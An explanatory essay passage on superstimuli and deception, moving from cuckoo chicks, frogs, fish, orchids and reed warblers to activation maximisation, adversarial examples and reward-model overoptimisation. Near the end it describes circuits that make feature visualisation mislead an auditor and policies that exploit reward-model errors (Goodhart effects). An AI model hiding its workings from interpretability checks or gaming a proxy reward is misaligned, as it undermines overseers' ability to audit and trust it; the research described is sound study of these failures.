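A chick of Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, an Asian species, also grows up alone and has to make up for the missing gapes. Each wing has a patch of bare yellow skin, the same colour as the inside of the chick's mouth. Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*, report that the chick displays a patch when a foster parent arrives with food, simulating a second open mouth. According to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*, the chicks got less food when the researchers covered the patches with black paint.

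The paint experiment shows that the patch increases feeding, but a parent that just liked yellow might also bring more food to a yellower nest. Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda (2005), in *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition*, saw foster parents try to put food onto the patch instead of into the chick's mouth. This suggests that the parents mistook the patch for a mouth, since a liking for yellow would not explain it. The response-only reading remains possible, because yellow skin might directly trigger the movement that delivers food. A parent that noticed the chick had not swallowed the food, and moved it to the real mouth, would behave more like an animal that wants to feed a chick.

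The patch may also exaggerate the colour of a host chick's gape rather than just copy it. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, compared the colours of parasite and host chicks as birds would see them, which earlier work on gapes had not done. The parasite's gape and patch reflected more ultraviolet light, which birds can see and people cannot. That could make them a superstimulus in a dark nest, but the paper leaves open whether hosts respond more strongly to the exaggerated colour.

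### Preferences older than the signal

A signal can also spread because it suits a bias that receivers already have. To show that this has happened, biologists need evidence that the bias is older than the signal. Simulated networks with hidden preferences suggest that such biases are possible, but only comparisons between related species can show that an animal's bias came before the signal.

The best-known case is the túngara frog of Central America. A male calls with a falling "whine" that is enough to attract a female, and he can add one or more short "chucks". Michael Ryan and Stanley Rand found that females prefer a whine with chucks. They also added chucks to the call of a related species whose males never make them, and females of that species preferred the altered call. Ryan and Rand inferred that the two species had inherited the preference from a common ancestor, and that male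 túngara frogs later evolved a sound that exploited it.

This inference is uncertain because it rests on only a few species. The two species could have evolved the preference separately, or their ancestor could have had chucks that one line of descendants lost. Ron (2008) tested more of the frog's relatives and concluded that the comparison did not support the idea that the preference is older than the chuck. The experiments still show that females of one species respond to a sound their own males do not make, but they no longer establish whether the preference or the signal evolved first.

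Even if Ryan and Rand were right that the preference for chucks evolved before the chucks themselves, a female frog that approaches a chucking male would not be mistaken, because she finds a male of her own species who can fertilise her eggs. Her preference may have begun as an accident of how her ear works, but it can still be a real preference.

Some male fiddler crabs exploit a different response by building small pillars of mud beside their burrows. Females tend to run to upright objects when exposed on open ground, so the pillars attract them. Biologists call this a sensory trap because the male's signal triggers a response that evolved for another purpose. But a female looking for cover does find it there, so the signal doesn't necessarily give her a false belief.

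### Fish that stopped biting

Macías Garcia and Ramirez (2005) studied a sensory trap that seems to have changed over evolutionary time. Males of some goodeids, a group of small Mexican freshwater fish, have a yellow band at the end of the tail that looks like a wriggling worm or insect larva. Females may bite at it as if it were food. This draws them close to the male, but they get no food and he gets bitten on the tail.

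Macías Garcia and Ramirez compared how females of different species responded to the band, both as food and as an ornament. Females bit at it even in species whose males lack one, which suggests that the feeding response is older than the ornament. In species with well-developed bands, females were less inclined to bite, but the band still attracted them to males, so the feeding and mating responses had become separate.

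Females' attraction to banded males did not weaken along with their biting, as it should have if they had approached only because they mistook the band for food. Their choice of mates therefore no longer seems to depend on that mistake. The original feeding response probably explains why the band exists, but it reveals little about what these females now seek in a male.

Females may like the band for itself, or treat it as a sign of a healthy male. Macías Garcia and Ramirez favour the view that the band has become an honest signal, because it burdens the male and weaker males are less able to bear it. The band would then make a female more confident that the male is in good condition, and she would value his condition rather than the band itself. An experimenter could test this by giving females other evidence about males' condition while keeping the males' bands the same.

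The comparison is between species, so the difference could have evolved without any female learning that the band was not a worm. But the result counts against assigning one value to everything that attracts an animal. The same yellow band can affect both feeding and mating, and selection can weaken one response while leaving the other.

### Flowers that attract mates

Sexually deceptive orchids have no nectar. Their flowers release compounds that match or resemble the scent a female wasp or bee uses to attract males, and many also look or feel somewhat like her. A male lands, tries to mate with the flower, and leaves carrying pollen. Some flowers release more scent than a female does, which makes them plausible superstimuli.

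The male's behaviour can pass both the convergence test and the pursuit test, but a fooled animal would pass them too. The male flies to the flower, grips it and attempts to copulate, which takes time he could spend looking for a female. Gaskett and colleagues (2008) found that males of one Australian wasp often ejaculate on the tongue orchids they pollinate.

Males' responses to repeated encounters are more informative. In field trials by Peakall (1990), male wasps arrived quickly when orchids appeared at a new spot, but visits soon declined. Moving the flowers a short distance brought the males back. A male seeking the scent itself would have no obvious reason to leave a place full of it. The avoidance therefore favours the view that the males were looking for females and had not found any, though conditioning could also explain it. Their return suggests that they had learned to avoid a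 place rather than to recognise an orchid.

A wasp that ejaculates on an orchid fails by the standard of natural selection, because the act produces no offspring. But a wasp probably has no way of knowing whether a mating led to offspring. If it pursues copulation itself, it may have achieved its goal. To call the response an error by the wasp's own standards, we would need evidence that it prefers the female once it has had the chance to learn the difference between her and the flower.

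### Beetles on bottles

A superstimulus can also arise without any search for one. Gwynne and Rentz (1983) found males of a large Australian jewel beetle trying to mate with brown beer bottles by a roadside. The glass resembled the female's shiny brown wing cases, and small bumps near the base of the bottle reflected light much as the pits in her wing cases do. When Gwynne and Rentz set out four bottles, beetles soon came to two of them, and the males would not leave unless removed. Ants attacked one male while it was still trying to mate.

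We can learn more about a wasp's response from an orchid's scent than about a beetle's response from a beer bottle's shape, because the scent evolved over many generations in which more attractive variants replaced less attractive ones. The bottle is a single chance match, and people notice such matches while ignoring the countless discarded objects that attract no beetles. The males' persistence under attack may show only that nothing about the bottle ends the response.

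Biologists call such cases evolutionary traps. An animal relies on a cue that used to lead it to good choices, but after a sudden change in the environment, the cue leads it to worse ones. Mayflies find water by the polarised light it reflects, and some lay their eggs on asphalt, which can polarise light more strongly than a stream does. In a severe trap, the animal prefers the harmful option to a better one that is still available.

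The theory measures harm by survival and reproduction, so it applies whether or not the animal is mistaken. A mayfly that lays on asphalt loses its eggs whether it mistook the asphalt for water or simply sought polarised light. Exploitation differs from an accidental trap mainly because the exploiter can evolve in response. A host's defences put pressure on the cuckoo to evolve better signals, whereas bottles would not become more attractive if beetles evolved to ignore them.

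### When resistance reveals a mistake

Animals may stop responding to a deceptive signal because individuals learn, or because selection changes the response they inherit. Inherited resistance shows that responding reduced their ancestors' fitness, but not that any ancestor failed to get what it wanted. To show that an animal is making a mistake by its own standards, we need evidence from applying the correction test to that individual.

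Reed warblers come close to providing such evidence in how they treat eggs. They learn what their own eggs look like and sometimes throw out odd ones, but rejection is risky when the cuckoo's egg is a good match. Davies calculates how many of its own eggs a warbler has left to raise, on average, if it accepts the cuckoo's egg and if it tries to reject it. A cuckoo replaces one of the usual four eggs with its own. A warbler that tries to remove it picks the wrong egg 30 per cent of the time, and the cuckoo chick then destroys the rest. The other 70 per cent of the time, it removes the right egg but breaks, on average, half an egg of its own, leaving 2.5. Rejection therefore leaves an average of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs.

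| Policy | Nest without a cuckoo egg | Nest with a cuckoo egg |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every egg | 4.0 | 0 |
| Reject a suspected egg | 3.6 | 1.75 |

If cuckoos parasitise a proportion p of nests, accepting and rejecting do equally well when 4(1 − p) = 3.6(1 − p) + 1.75p, which gives p of about 0.19. Acceptance is better below that rate. Across Britain the rate is about 6 per cent, at which accepting leaves 3.76 eggs on average and rejecting leaves 3.49. A warbler that keeps a cuckoo's egg may therefore be wrong about the egg and still be following the best policy open to it, so its acceptance is not evidence that it values cuckoo eggs.

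Warblers accepted 97 per cent of well-matched model eggs under ordinary conditions, but rejected such eggs in 56 per cent of cases when researchers also placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. The cuckoo changed the evidence about where the egg had come from without changing how the egg looked. A preference for that kind of egg would not predict the difference, but a warbler trying to keep its own eggs and remove a cuckoo's would behave this way. However, the sight of a cuckoo might trigger rejection directly, so the result does not rule out the response-only reading.

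The warblers also rejected fewer odd eggs as cuckoos became scarcer. At Wicken Fen, the English wetland where Davies worked, parasitism fell from 22 per cent of nests in 1985 to between 2 and 6 per cent in 1995–97. Rejection of poorly matched model eggs fell from 75 to 25 per cent of nests, probably too quickly for genetic change to explain. Individual birds seem to adjust to the risk, which is easier to explain if rejection depends on an estimate than if it is a fixed reaction to odd eggs.

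Yet the same species accepts almost any chick. A. Lotem proposed in 1993 that learning to recognise chicks would be dangerous for hosts of the common cuckoo. A pair whose first brood was a lone cuckoo would learn that its young look like cuckoos and would then reject all its own later chicks, so it is better for hosts to accept every chick. The warbler may therefore have no way to find out what the chick is, and its continued feeding does not show that it would still choose the cuckoo if it knew.

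Some hosts do abandon cuckoo chicks. Australian superb fairy-wrens tell cuckoos from their own young by the structure of their begging calls. In a Czech population, reed warblers deserted about 15 per cent of cuckoo chicks before the chicks left the nest. Grim (2006), in *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host*, found that the warblers deserted in response to the length of care rather than because they recognised the chick as foreign. Warbler chicks normally stay in the nest for 11 or 12 days and cuckoos for about 18, so Grim swapped broods of different ages to make some parents care for warbler chicks for longer than usual.

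Some of these parents deserted too, although the chicks belonged to their own species. Desertion depended on how long the parents had been feeding at that nest. The amount of work did not explain it, because parents also abandoned single chicks that needed less than half as much food as an ordinary brood. The sudden change in the chicks' appearance was an unlikely trigger, because desertion typically came three to six days after the swap. A warbler that abandons a cuckoo may therefore be responding to how long it has been feeding, without having learned anything about the chick.

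## Inputs synthesised to excite neurons and network features

Activation maximisation searches for the input that most excites a chosen neuron, unit or feature. The search is comparable to the evolution of the cuckoo's begging call, which took many generations, but researchers who can measure a neuron's response directly can run it in an afternoon. They also know which part of the system is responding, which was uncertain in the work on gulls.

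### How activation maximisation works

Evans (2019), in *Sensory Optimization*, writes the goal as

x* = argmax f(x)

where f(x) is the strength of the response to an image x, and x* is the image for which it is highest. The formula leaves much open. The researcher still has to decide what counts as the response, how to look for x*, which images to allow and when to stop, and each decision affects the picture that comes out.

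The brain model TRIBE v2 predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain, 104 of which make up the fusiform face area. To produce the face-like image, *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* used gradient ascent from five random starting images to maximise the average prediction for those 104 points minus the average for the rest of the brain. Without the subtraction, the search tended to find images that excited many regions at once.

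The study also needed an image prior, which is any restriction on the images a search can reach or any preference among them. It built each image from waves on a coarse 64-by-64 grid, kept it grey, and added a small penalty to discourage fine texture. Each search stopped after 3,000 steps. The main result was the image with the highest final prediction, although another image showed a more recognisable face. All five searches produced facial features, but a stronger predicted response did not reliably mean clearer features.

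The best synthesised image had a predicted response of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a line drawing and −0.020 for random noise. But the comparison included only one photograph and one drawing, so the fourfold difference may be much smaller when the synthesised image is compared with the best of many photographs.

Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, define a super stimulus as an image that excites a unit more than any picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their main example is a unit in the last layer of CaffeNet, an image classifier. The best of 1,431,167 ImageNet pictures gave it an activation of 40.55, while an image optimised to excite the unit gave it 72.42, about 1.8 times as much. They found super stimuli for the vast majority of the units they tried, in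 several networks.

Their method, XDream, needs only the response to each image, whereas gradient ascent requires knowing every connection in the network, which nobody knows for a brain. A generator, a network trained to turn a list of numbers into an image, makes 20 images from 20 lists. A genetic algorithm then favours the lists whose images produced the strongest responses, mixes them, makes small random changes and feeds the new lists back to the generator. In the example, this ran for 500 rounds, and the response stopped rising after about 300.

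### How the image prior changes the picture

A search with no prior usually raises the response, but the result often looks like noise. Loosening the constraints even modestly can have a similar effect. When the TRIBE v2 search could use colour, the predicted response hardly changed (0.343 instead of 0.339), but a pink and teal texture spread over the face. With colour, the search raised the response partly through patterns that have nothing to do with faces as people see them.

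A strong prior creates the opposite problem, since the image may look meaningful only because the generator can't draw anything else. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, tested this by running two searches for the same neurons at the same time. One used a generator that produces textures and loose patterns, and the other used one that produces realistic pictures of whole objects. They recorded from macaque visual cortex and mixed the two sets of images so that any drift in the recording would affect both.

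At one site in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that responds to complex shapes, the texture search ended with a brown curved surface and the object search with a bird-like creature on grass. The site fired at about the same rate for both. Someone who saw only the second image might conclude that these cells detect birds. But both images contained a curved edge, which in the second was the bird's neck. Wang and Ponce found more local overlap of this kind between images from the same site than between images from different sites.

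The prior also affected whether the search succeeded. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, the texture search succeeded in all 10 sessions and the object search in none. In the inferotemporal cortex, the two succeeded about equally often, in 67 and 65 of 106 sessions. A failed search may therefore mean only that the generator could not produce images the cells respond to.

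Some researchers prefer to change the network rather than the search. Evans describes images from a network trained to resist adversarial changes. They look like dogs, birds and insects, although the network had learned only to tell animals apart. But these images don't show what an ordinary network relies on. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that priors added to make explanations readable hide features that the network uses. If they are right, an accurate account of what excites the face area of TRIBE v2 should include the pink and teal texture.

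### Searches guided by living neurons

Three groups published tests in living animals in 2019. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used XDream on the inferotemporal cortex of six macaques. The monkeys looked at a fixed point while each image appeared for a tenth of a second. Each round had 40 images. The algorithm kept the ten that drew the most firing unchanged for the next round and made 30 new ones. Experiments ran for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours.

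Responses to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, almost always by rising steadily. The strongest response to a synthetic image was clearly higher than the strongest response to a natural one in 24 experiments and clearly lower in one. The other 21 showed no clear difference.

The search for images that excite one neuron repeatedly produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Of 2,550 natural pictures, the neuron responded most strongly to those of monkeys' faces and torsos. Another site responded slightly more to photographs of an animal-care worker in a mask and gown than to any image the search produced. The images synthesised for that site somewhat resembled the worker, so experience had evidently shaped what these cells respond to.

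Ponce and colleagues suggest that the synthetic images may lie further along the cells' tuning axes than anything the animal would normally see, as the overlap model would predict. But the evidence is weaker than for network units. Xiao and Kreiman note that experiments on neurons typically show between 100 and 10,000 pictures, and estimate that the best picture in a sample that small excites a neuron much less than the best in ImageNet would. So a synthetic image that excites a neuron more than any of 2,550 photographs might still excite it less than something the monkey sees in its life.

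An image synthesised to excite a neuron can help predict which natural images excite that neuron, even if the synthetic image looks like none of them. Ponce and colleagues searched large collections for natural pictures that an image classifier represented similarly to the synthetic one. The neurons responded more to these than to pictures the classifier represented differently.

Walker and Sinz (2019) used a method they call an inception loop to study the primary visual cortex of mice. On the first day, they recorded the responses of more than 2,000 neurons to about 5,000 natural images and trained a network to predict them. Overnight, they used gradient ascent on the network to find the image with the highest predicted response for each of 150 neurons. On later days, they showed those images to the same mouse and recorded from the same neurons.

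The optimised images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, although textbooks describe cells in this area as detectors of oriented edges. In one mouse, 131 of 150 neurons responded more to the optimised images than to the best simple edge pattern. When the comparison was with the best of 5,000 new natural images, cropped and matched for contrast, 114 neurons responded more to the optimised image. The difference was statistically significant for 52 of these, while 11 other neurons responded significantly more to the natural image.

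The highest-scoring natural patches looked strikingly like the optimised images, so for these mouse cells the search seems to have produced a cleaner version of something common in natural scenes. The gull's rod is different because its most effective feature, the white stripes, appears nowhere on the parent.

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo at MIT also optimised images on a model and then tested them on the brain, this time in macaque V4, a middle stage of the visual system. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, the target neurons were about 40 per cent more active for the synthetic images than for natural ones. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes the "natural" images as 640 greyscale pictures of computer-rendered objects on random backgrounds, so they were partly artificial themselves.

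The MIT team's model was nearly 90 per cent accurate at predicting responses to natural images but only about 54 per cent accurate for synthetic ones. Searching a model for the images with the highest predicted responses will turn up some whose predictions are high only because the model is wrong. The TRIBE v2 study may have this problem, because it did not test its image on people. The image is a superstimulus for the model, but it is unknown whether it would excite a person's face area more than a photograph does. Testing this is feasible, since *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* used a similar model to design images and found that they altered activity in people's brains.

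Later work suggests that a neuron's single best image gives only part of what it encodes. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* looked for images that differ from a neuron's best one but excite it nearly as well. Images that differed less from the best one, but in random directions, drew only 55 per cent of the response that the images found by this search did. The peak is therefore more like a ridge than a point, and a single image shows only one of the combinations that would excite the neuron strongly. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* adds that many neurons respond in a graded way to most images, so the images that excite them least also carry information about what they encode.

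### Adversarial inputs as failures or as real features

If a search produces an input that looks like noise, either the network has a flaw or it has found a pattern that people cannot see. Researchers have debated the same two explanations for adversarial examples. They had mostly treated these inputs as failures caused by too little data or by the strange geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Ilyas and colleagues argued that many of them exploit patterns that predict the right answer.

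"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the most damaging small change allowed. Suppose a faint texture measures +0.1 in pictures of cats and −0.1 in pictures of dogs, with little variation. It identifies the animal well, but an attacker who can shift the measurement by 0.2 can make a cat's texture measure the same as a dog's. The same shift would barely affect ear shape if it measured +5 in cats and −5 in dogs. Training for accuracy alone does not favour ear shape over texture.

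To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered ordinary training images so that a trained network would misclassify them, then relabelled each image with the network's wrong answer. A picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat", so the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal ones with correct labels. If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second should have learned nothing useful.

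| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal images from a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10 per cent. The last row is the most convincing because every dog there might be labelled a cat and every cat something else, so a network that learned from visible shapes would get the normal images wrong. The tested network's score must come from the small alterations, which contained information about real cats.

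Ilyas and colleagues allow that other causes of adversarial examples may exist, and they cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built some that fool one network but not others. A network trained on these examples learns nothing that works on normal images. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call such cases adversarial bugs and propose identifying them by training four more copies of the network from different random starting points, then running the copies on the image before and after the attack. If the copies' predictions also change, the attack has altered a feature of the data; otherwise, it has exploited a flaw specific to the original network.

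The two kinds also differ in how well they survive small random rotations, crops and colour changes. After these changes, 95 per cent of images from a standard attack kept the false label, whereas 86 per cent of the images built to fool only one network went back to the original picture's label. Bugs made up a sizeable share of the successful attacks when the permitted change was very small, and real features predominated as it grew. Crawford and colleagues think most cases lie between the two.

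This is a form of the convergence test and has the test's usual limit. The copies learned from the same images, so they could all make the same mistake about whether there is a cat.

On either account, the network has misclassified the altered dog, so the detector has been fooled. But if Ilyas and colleagues are right, the network detected the texture correctly and erred in treating it as a sign of a cat. Neander's frog likewise sees a small, dark, moving thing accurately. A noise-like superstimulus that looks meaningless to a person may contain a cue that worked well throughout training.

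Networks and people also differ on inputs that do not produce extreme responses. *MAME* defines metamers as inputs that differ physically but that a system processes as equivalent. To make one for a network, a researcher adjusts a picture until the network's internal activity matches its activity for an unrelated target picture. Ilyas and colleagues did something similar in another experiment. With an ordinary network, the finished image still tended to look like the starting picture, although the network represented it much like the target. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used metamers to compare networks with biological perception and found that the two ignore different changes in the input.

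An exact metamer also limits what any test of values could find. If two images produce the same activity at some layer, every later stage receives the same information and must treat them alike. A system that seeks real trucks will also seek the metamer of a truck, and it will not learn that this is a mistake unless the correction reaches it through something other than that layer.

### Whether the images explain a unit

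Researchers first used activation maximisation on networks to find out what each unit does, a use they call feature visualisation. For several years they judged the resulting images mostly by eye. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how much the images help. They showed people pictures that strongly excite a unit, then asked which of two new photographs would excite it more.

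People who had seen synthetic images chose correctly 82 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. People who had seen natural photographs that strongly excite the unit chose correctly 92 per cent of the time and answered faster. Experts did no better than lay people. The design somewhat favours the natural images, because the examples and the test photographs came from the same collection and both drew extreme responses. The test is still fair for anyone who wants to know how a unit behaves on ordinary pictures. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), by some of the same researchers, examines whether the images help people understand what causes a unit to respond.

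Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, cite both studies as evidence that people often struggle to make sense of the synthetic images. They also showed that a unit's best image can be completely unrelated to its normal work. They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. The new unit A then computes, in outline,

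A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number and ReLU turns negative values into zero. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term vanishes and A equals F. During a search for the best image, E is 0, so the second term vanishes and A equals D. The unit responds to feathers in every photograph, but its best image is a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues replaced every unit in the last layer of an image classifier in this way, and its accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. By changing the circuit slightly, they could make the search produce the Mona Lisa. A second method, which needed no separate classifier, added units that stay silent unless the response rises above anything a photograph produces, as it does when a search finds a superstimulus. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same best image, and the network's accuracy did not change.

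Nobody expects most networks to contain such circuits, though a company could build one to mislead an auditor. If a synthetic image of a cat shows which features a network uses to recognise cats, it should excite much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. More worryingly, Geirhos and colleagues found that even in ordinary networks, the synthetic images mostly excite different units. They also proved that no one can guarantee that the method is reliable for a network they know nothing else about.

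The images still have some value despite these failures, since 82 per cent is far better than guessing and the images evolved from monkey neurons predicted responses to new photographs. But the peak of f(x) does not establish its values on ordinary inputs, which have to be measured using ordinary inputs.

### Detecting something and wanting it

A neuron in V4 does not search for anything. The bioengineer Aaron Batista was using a harmless figure of speech when he commented on the MIT experiment for MIT News and described the neuron as seeing "the stimulus it had always been searching for".

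A feature that detects something an animal fears has an image that excites it most, as does one that detects food. Suppose a monkey has one feature that responds to snakes and another that responds to fruit. Activation maximisation would produce an intensely snake-like picture and an intensely fruit-like one, but neither search would show that the monkey runs from snakes and eats fruit. In the formula r(x) = Σ P(z|x) V(z), the search has found an input that increases something used to compute P. It does not determine the size of V, or even whether V is positive.

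These experiments don't show whether the monkeys wanted to see the images, because the monkeys had no choice. They looked at a fixed point while the images appeared and disappeared. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* offers slightly better evidence, because it relates images evolved to excite neurons to where monkeys look. But animals look at threats and puzzles as well as at things they like. It would be better evidence if a monkey gave up juice to press a lever that brought back the image that most excited its neuron, though the problems with the pursuit test would still apply.

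Optimising an input shows what activates a feature. In a language model, researchers can also study what the feature does once active by steering, which means changing the network's internal activity directly. They replace an activation h with h + αv, where v is the feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change.

Suppose a model has a direction that is active on French text. The natural passages that activate it most would be ordinary French. A prompt optimised to raise the activation by swapping words or parts of words might be a jumble of accents and endings that no French speaker would write. Neither the passages nor the prompt would show how the rest of the model uses the direction. If a researcher steers along it while the model answers a question in English, the model may switch to French, start talking about France or carry on as before, and the jumbled prompt is compatible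 with all three outcomes.

Steering can create the same problem as a superstimulus. A large steering coefficient α can push the later layers into a state that no text would produce, and the model's behaviour in that state may be unrepresentative. An effect that already appears at strengths found in ordinary text is better evidence of how the model normally behaves.

A model that writes French under steering has not shown that it wants to write French, just as a knee-jerk reflex does not show a wish to kick. But steering can help to separate P from V if researchers also track what the model takes to be true. If steering a feature changes both the model's account of its situation and its choices, and the choices fit the new account, the feature is probably part of a detector. If the account stays the same but the choices change, the feature may be part of what the model values, or it may drive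 the behaviour directly. To tell which, researchers would have to block the model's usual way of reaching the outcome and see whether it finds new ones.

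## Optimising answers against a reward model

Activation maximisation does not show what a feature's strong response means for the rest of the system. A reward model's high scores are easier to interpret, because people can check them against their own judgement. Developers also routinely search for high-scoring answers when they train a policy on a reward model's scores.

### From comparisons to scores

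A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt and gives each answer a number, r. The usual method, called the Bradley–Terry model, turns two of these numbers into the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 73 per cent. Training minimises −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person actually made. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls this procedure conventional. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. The loss also doesn't directly constrain the scores of answers unlike any that people compared.

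The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model moves away from its starting behaviour, hoping to keep its answers among those that the reward model judges accurately.

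### A gold scorer in place of people

Both methods can find answers that the reward model overrates, but measuring how often this happens takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

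They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which compares the new policy's probabilities with the starting policy's. For each answer, one takes the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, then averages over the answers the new policy gives. A policy that always gave one answer, which the starting policy gave 1 per cent of the time, would have a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. They defined d as the square root of the KL divergence and found that the gold score R followed

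R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. R is zero for the starting policy and is measured in standard deviations of the gold score.

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n (both numbers are invented). The gold score then peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.

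| Answers sampled, n | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Picking the answer with the highest proxy score from 22,000 candidates would give no better result than picking it from six, even though the proxy score would keep rising as the number of candidates grew. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it would reach 1.36 at d = 2.7 and return to zero at d = 7.4.

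Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the gold score for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to the starting policy.

Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training them on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Making the policy larger did not make the decline start earlier. A penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

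### What later work has changed

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, several generations behind current ones, and they left the effect of the amount of data without a formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theory, the largest possible gain in gold score grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The part that depends on K matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues saw. The part that depends on M comes from a limit on information. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in the theory they reveal nothing about any others, so the policy can at best find the best of those 2M. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the ceiling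 by only about 40 per cent. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has nothing reliable left to work with.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the best gold score achievable with the smallest proxy. For that proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better than the formula when the comparisons were noisy, but the square root fitted significantly better for the larger proxies. The close fit is somewhat surprising because the theory treats the quality of each answer as independent, whereas real reward models generalise between similar answers. Like the 2022 work, the tests used no human judgements. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policy, and instead used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled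 answers that approximates reinforcement learning.

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and replace the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the gold score. With the invented constants used above for reinforcement learning, a distance of 4 would yield a gold score of 1.2 in one round and 4.0 in four rounds. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that overoptimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three.

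### Goodhart's law at the extremes

Gao and colleagues treat the decline as a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four kinds in 2018, two of which matter most here. The first, regressional Goodhart, requires only random error. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, answers with a proxy score 2 above average will have gold scores only 1 above average, on average, because selecting for a high proxy score favours noise as much as quality. The gold score rises less than the proxy score, but it still rises with more optimisation, so regressional Goodhart cannot explain the decline.

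Extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship that held for ordinary answers breaks down for extreme ones, can explain this. If longer answers were nearly always better in the comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a search will then find answers far longer than anyone wants. The rats trained to respond to the louder of two noises extrapolated in the same way. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to this effect.

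How bad the highest-scoring answers are depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the answer's true quality and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They proved that if reward under the starting policy is heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the errors cause the heavy tail, these policies give answers no better than the starting policy's, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

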